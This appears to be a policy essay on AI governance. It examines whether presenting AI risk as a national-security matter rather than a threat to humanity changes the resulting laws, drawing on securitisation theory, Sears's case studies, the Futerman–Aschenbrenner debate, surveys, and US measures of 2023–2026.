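Congress may increase the testing centre's budget. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill he co-wrote before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027. That bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. If the centre kept its 2025 mandate, it could spend all of that on cyberattacks, biology and Chinese models, and none on loss of control.

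## Does arguing from national security change the measures that result?

People who worry about extinction often present their proposals as national-security measures, because officials already accept that foreign adversaries are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, list loss of control as a national-security problem alongside strategic competition and terrorism. This framing may win over a senator who would dismiss talk of extinction, but it may also influence who has to comply with the law, which agency enforces it and how much the government keeps secret. Advocates could then end up with a law that does little to reduce the risk of extinction.

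### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in the 1990s. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI and describe its main parts:

- **Speaker.** Someone with authority, such as a minister or a leading scientist, declares that something valuable might not survive.
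- **Referent object.** This is the thing in danger, usually a state.
- **Threat.** This is whatever endangers it.
- **Exceptional measures.** The speaker asks for action outside ordinary politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers.
- **Audience.** The people whose consent matters accept or reject the claim. If they reject it, the issue stays in ordinary politics.

The theory is about persuasion, so it applies whether or not the threat is real. In most years, road accidents kill far more people in rich countries than terrorism does, but of the two, only terrorism has led governments to hold suspects without trial.

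The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits the theory well. The commerce secretary presented foreign access to the two AI models as a national danger and restricted it without a vote in Congress. Anthropic tried to move the issue back into ordinary politics by asking for a law with clear rules instead.

The referent object, meaning the thing presented as under threat, can also be larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver call securitisation at this scale *macrosecuritisation*. In its broadest form, the referent object is humanity as a whole.

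### Sears's study of threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so often do too little about dangers to everyone. He finished it shortly before he died in March 2023, and *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces its summary. Sears contrasts two ways of presenting the same danger. *National securitisation* treats it as a threat to the state, usually from a rival, and calls for more power. *Humanity securitisation* treats it as a threat to the whole species from the technology itself, and calls for restraint by all the great powers. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) had already proposed a security policy centred on human survival and warned that the national-security approach could make some existential threats worse.

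Sears studied ten attempts to persuade states that something threatened humanity. He counted an attempt as a failure if a credible speaker had warned of the danger and proposed a way to escape it, but states didn't do enough to reduce or remove the danger.

| Result | Threats |
|---|---|
| Success, at least in part | Spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole |
| Failure | International control of atomic energy, abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss, AI |

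He studied three of these in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He concluded that success depends on agreement between the great powers, and that attempts fail when national securitisation prevails and leaders fear each other more than the shared danger. Three conditions influence which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much domestic influence the groups promoting each account have, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat.

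Other scholars would classify some of the cases differently. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a Cambridge researcher who knew him, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union broke it and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also thinks Sears should have considered the limits on missile defences, a good example of cooperation between great powers. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, count no successes on nuclear weapons or climate change. They look for the explanation in time rather than rivalry, since anyone who warns of an existential threat is also saying that humanity's time may run out. There are only ten cases, so reclassifying one or two changes the pattern. It is also too early to call AI a failure.

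The biological weapons case raises a further problem for Sears. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States ended its programme to make adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and states gave up their programmes for national-security reasons before they negotiated the treaty. So one of the main successes Sears cites began partly with national self-interest. Arguing from national security may do little harm when the same action protects both the nation and humanity.

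### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, including uranium mines, and inspect the rest. A country that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and the controls set up later. Neither gave way, and by the end of the year the plan had failed.

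Baruch did appeal to humanity. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes his speech, in which he presented the choice as one between world peace and world destruction. The problem was that each side took a risk if it moved first. If the Americans gave up their bombs before inspections worked, the Soviet Union could build its own in secret. If the Soviet Union let inspectors in first, it would reveal its military secrets while the Americans kept their monopoly.

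This suggests that the framing mostly reflected an existing rivalry. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks. No choice of words would have settled who had to disarm first. The balance of power is one of Sears's three conditions, so he doesn't claim that words work alone. Lewis-Jones, who also wants security policy to protect humanity, thinks the main task is to restore relations between the great powers.

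Framing may still have had some effect. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control, and they lost influence once the security establishment took over the issue. Rivalry also doesn't always prevent an agreement, since the two superpowers signed the biological weapons treaty in the middle of the Cold War. But biological weapons were much less useful to them than nuclear ones, so they gave up less. AI is closer to the atomic bomb in this respect. It could bring great military and economic power, and officials will be reluctant to give that up however an advocate describes the danger.

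### Futerman against Aschenbrenner

In the summer of 2024 Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, used Sears's work to attack Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had summed up his position by saying that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that the United States must be first, and that it must not get this wrong. He most feared that China or another adversary would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He hoped to use a lead of one or two years for safety, and thought it might allow six extra months of alignment research.

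Aschenbrenner presented a government takeover of AI development as inevitable. The newsletter *Control Plane* quotes a similar forecast, in which cloud providers, laboratories and the government form a joint venture and intelligence agencies run the laboratories' security. If these forecasts are right, someone who cares about safety has good reason to help the government do it well.

Futerman replied that such a forecast helps bring about what it predicts. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China, and only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity. The essay also dismissed proposals to pause AI as "clearly not the way" without saying why. Word counts are a crude measure, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classify the essay as national securitisation, with the "free world" as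 the thing to protect and China as the main threat.

Futerman's best argument is that a national project would keep racing even when it was far ahead. Aschenbrenner has to persuade officials that national survival depends on being first, and then, to use the lead for safety, persuade the same officials that they can slow down without endangering the country. The Manhattan Project went on after the German bomb project had failed, and in the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" that didn't exist. Futerman wanted AI experts to warn governments about the danger to humanity instead, as scientists had done with some success over nuclear winter and the ozone hole.

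Some readers who replied to Futerman agreed that Aschenbrenner had ignored alternatives, but thought he might still be right about what to do. One argued that JD Vance, then running for vice-president, seemed to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, so national-security officials might be the only people able to change Republicans' minds. The reader asked what options remained if an appeal to humanity and a pause were both unlikely. Futerman answered that ordinary regulation remained, and that a national-security campaign would endanger that too.

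The same reader also noticed that a step in Futerman's argument was circular. Futerman had written that national securitisation is dangerous "definitionally", because Sears defines failure as not dealing with the threat. A definition can't show what causes failure, and Futerman admitted he had put this badly. His case therefore depends on how well Sears's historical examples support it.

The events of 2026 partly support both Futerman and his critics. A Republican White House did begin to act on AI risk for security reasons, as the critics had hoped. But when Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace in September, President Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent answered that winning mattered more, which is the response Futerman feared. Neither side's theory quite fits the diplomacy, because alarm about national security also helped start a conversation with China. According to The Cairo Review's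 *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a dialogue on governing frontier models was under consideration when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, mainly because of Anthropic's hacking model Mythos.

### Leicht's doubts, and what happened in 2026

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, also doubted that a government takeover of AI was inevitable. He saw little sign that security agencies were taking over AI. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget. When Trump announced a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The Chinese government seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

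Leicht also gave reasons to expect this to continue. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, and competition between American companies worked well. A government takeover would cost a great deal, and the technology investors in Trump's coalition opposed both public spending and interference. He thought several groups had reasons to talk as if securitisation were certain:

- Large AI developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors.
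- Defence technology companies wanted contracts. (Scale AI, run by one of the three authors of *Superintelligence Strategy*, had just won one.)
- Safety advocates wanted a message that Republicans would accept.
- Other people used "the government will step in" as another way of saying that AI would be a very big deal.

Leicht argued that if enough people prepare for securitisation, they may cause it. He noted that his doubts could prove wrong if an outside shock made officials act.

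Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was such a shock. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that large companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that officials then showed interest in restricting AI. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as dangerous. This is securitisation by Leicht's definition, because a decision about AI moved from civilian and commercial circles to a security agency. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes the restrictions on access to frontier models as securitisation. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that OpenAI accepted a rollout of GPT-5.6 under government supervision, and that leaders increasingly treat such models as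 strategic assets.

But Leicht was right about the obstacles. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House acted in June only after figures close to Silicon Valley had pushed back, and it made the vetting voluntary. Private companies still own and pay for the leading models, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days. The government's involvement is much less than the nationalisation some had predicted.

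At least one of the costs he predicted has also appeared. He warned that securitisation would weaken expert criticism and democratic oversight, because officials could say that outsiders don't know the secret facts. The government has since classified both its tests and the threshold for vetting a model. Efforts to keep advanced models away from bad actors could also take money and attention from repairing the weak computer systems that make AI-enabled attacks so dangerous, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

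### What officials and scientists actually write

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested some of these ideas on 25 US "speech acts", meaning documents or statements by people with authority. These came from government bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and CNN and the *New York Times*. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often the codes appeared together.

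They distinguish two kinds of security language. Speakers using *threat* language name an enemy and demand urgent, exceptional action. Those using *risk* language describe conditions that could lead to harm and recommend precautions that officials can maintain for years. The table gives rough estimates, based on their counts, of how often each kind of passage also concerned regulation or militarisation.

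| Code | Passages | Also "regulation" | Also "militarisation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 66 (5.8%) | 27 (2.4%) |
| Threat | 383 | 7 (1.8%) | 11 (2.9%) |
| Adversary | 255 | 1 (0.4%) | 18 (7.1%) |

Passages about risk were about three times as likely to mention regulation as passages about threats. Passages about adversaries mentioned regulation once and militarisation 18 times.

The same contrast appears between documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, regulation accounted for 20% of the codes and militarisation for under 2%. The figures were 3% and 11% in a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress. That report referred to China 696 times, while the scientific statements mostly referred to humanity. Some scientific statements used risk language to call for precautions and international rules, but the one-sentence statement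 on extinction that many AI researchers and executives signed in 2023 used threat language and compared AI with nuclear war.

These results show which ideas appear together in the texts, but not that the language caused any policy. A defence commission, for example, writes about adversaries because that is its job. The sample is also small and hand-picked. Still, the study is useful to advocates. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that how a speaker describes the danger, and which protective measures follow, matter more than whether the nation or humanity needs protection. Officials who present AI misuse as a serious national danger may require safeguards in biological models that protect everyone, while those who present China as the danger are more likely to militarise AI.

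*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang used software to score how much more often two terms appeared within the same 15 words than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 means always together.

| Texts | Terms most closely linked with "safety" (score) | Terms at the centre of enforcement |
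|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified bodies |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | AI-generated content, labelling |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials can't easily make the distinction that English-speaking advocates argue about. Guo and Zhang think Europe, America and China use the same vocabulary but regulate AI as different things: a product that needs a certificate in Europe, a system that needs to perform well in America, and part of the social order in China. A joint statement on "AI safety" may therefore not mean that the governments agree. But their analysis of which words appear close together in policy documents doesn't show what inspectors do, and the American documents include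 Biden's executive order, which Trump has revoked.

### Do voters respond to the framing?

The best test would describe the same AI law to some people as protection from China and to others as protection from extinction, then compare support between the two groups. The available surveys come close to this design but don't fully match it.

Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI weapons in spring 2025. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing them and 48% opposed it. When the question supposed that another country was building such weapons, support rose to 53%, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%. In this poll, mentioning a rival increased support for joining an arms race. The second question also added a new fact, so the change wasn't due to wording alone.

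GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment closer to the ideal. Some respondents read that an arms race with China could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. Others read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then judged two statements, one in favour of more military AI even if it worsened the arms race, and the other in favour of cooperation with China even if the United States lost some advantages. This design can show whether a message moves people towards racing or cooperation, but not whether security language increases support for a domestic safety rule, because neither statement contains one.

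*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 study in which people in seven countries, including the United States and China, judged hypothetical AI rules. The rules varied in their aim, in who enforced them, and in whether they were national or international. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. The study didn't compare security and extinction arguments. Its results suggest that the main resistance to safety rules may come from officials and companies rather than the public, although people judging a hypothetical rule don't have to worry about what a rival would do if their own country adopted it.

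### Security as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks people now use security arguments mostly against safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up regulation to win the AI race. His examples include Vice President Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 against "excessive regulation", and a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, whose supporters warned of losing to China. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

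If every country reasons this way, all of them remove their safeguards and none gains a lasting advantage. Abiri says the reasoning needs three assumptions, and he rejects them all:

1. **A lead lasts.** He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
2. **Regulation slows developers a lot.** He replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
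3. **Faster development makes the country safer.** He replies that it exposes the country to disinformation and cyberattacks now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

His second reply is well supported for mild rules, since Scott Alexander estimated that testing and reporting would cause a delay of only days, but it is weaker for long waiting periods. His first reply is also overstated, because a small gap in test scores can still represent several months of work, and chip controls may widen the gap.

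Abiri's examples are real, but Congress did not pass one of them, the ten-year ban. In 2026, however, the same fear of losing the lead delayed Trump's order on voluntary vetting. Just Security argues that the administration's focus on beating China kept it from seriously considering regulation, which left the government dependent on a company it was openly in conflict with. Grace Werner described the trade-off in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), writing that presenting AI as "us versus them" wins government support but also gives China a reason to race.

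Abiri's own case for regulation rests entirely on security. He argues that regulation makes a country safer from its enemies as well as from its own mistakes, so an official who cared only about their own country could accept the argument.

### What have security arguments achieved?

Supporters of a coalition can point to real laws and orders when they say that national security arguments have won measures that warnings about extinction had not. At the federal level, they are largely right. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously, and it is hard to imagine it doing the same for a bill to outlaw superintelligence. The table compares four measures with what someone worried about extinction would want from them.

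| Measure | Main argument for it | Binds American AI developers? | Covers loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls since 2022 | China's military power | No | No |
| Executive order of October 2023 | Risks to safety and national security | Yes, until January 2025 | Partly, through reports on safety tests |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Hacking | No, it is voluntary | Only if the model is also good at hacking |
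| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks to the public | Yes | Yes |

The two measures justified most by foreign enemies or hacking do the least about loss of control. The 2023 order did more, but it was revoked when the presidency changed hands, despite its basis in a defence law. It also came five months after the extinction statement, so it can't be credited to either argument alone. SB 53, which California passed through ordinary lawmaking, is the clearest exception to the claim that only national security arguments work. But a state has no army or foreign policy, so its legislators face less pressure to think about China.

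People who started from concern about existential risk contributed to the chip controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how some of them moved into government, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked for the National Security Commission on AI. Officials adopted the ideas that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate. Combined with the rivalry with China, these ideas became a strategy to do everything possible to stop China from getting AGI first. The officials accepted the claims about how powerful AI would be, but treated them as a reason to hurry.

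In June 2026, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei used Mythos as his main example of a national security threat and called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The White House had already chosen voluntary testing for hacking alone. Two days after Amodei's appeal, the Commerce Department restricted access to his company's models by users' nationality.

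Arguing from national security doesn't always change the measures that result. Britain renamed its AI institute to emphasise security and kept working on loss of control, and protecting model weights helps both goals whichever argument is used to justify it. The outcome seems to depend on whether a measure's text names loss of control. If advocates leave it out to win votes, officials probably won't add it later.

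Existential-risk advocates also have reasons to be careful about appealing to the survival of humanity. A government claiming to protect the species could demand even more secrecy and power than one claiming to protect a country. Belfield notes that securitisation could justify illegitimate or harmful policies, and Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Sears himself wondered who gets to define humanity, and for what purpose.

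*When is securitization morally required?* offers a test for when to appeal to national security or existential risk. Exceptional measures are permissible if they are more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives, and obligatory only after those alternatives have failed. By this test, advocates don't need emergency language for reporting and safety tests, which are normal in aviation and medicine. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system in which governments register, monitor and control every powerful AI model would probably require securitisation first. A worldwide cap on training, like the one MIRI proposes, would require at least as much securitisation. It would also need China's agreement, and Chinese officials are unlikely to sign a treaty that Americans have promoted as protection against China.
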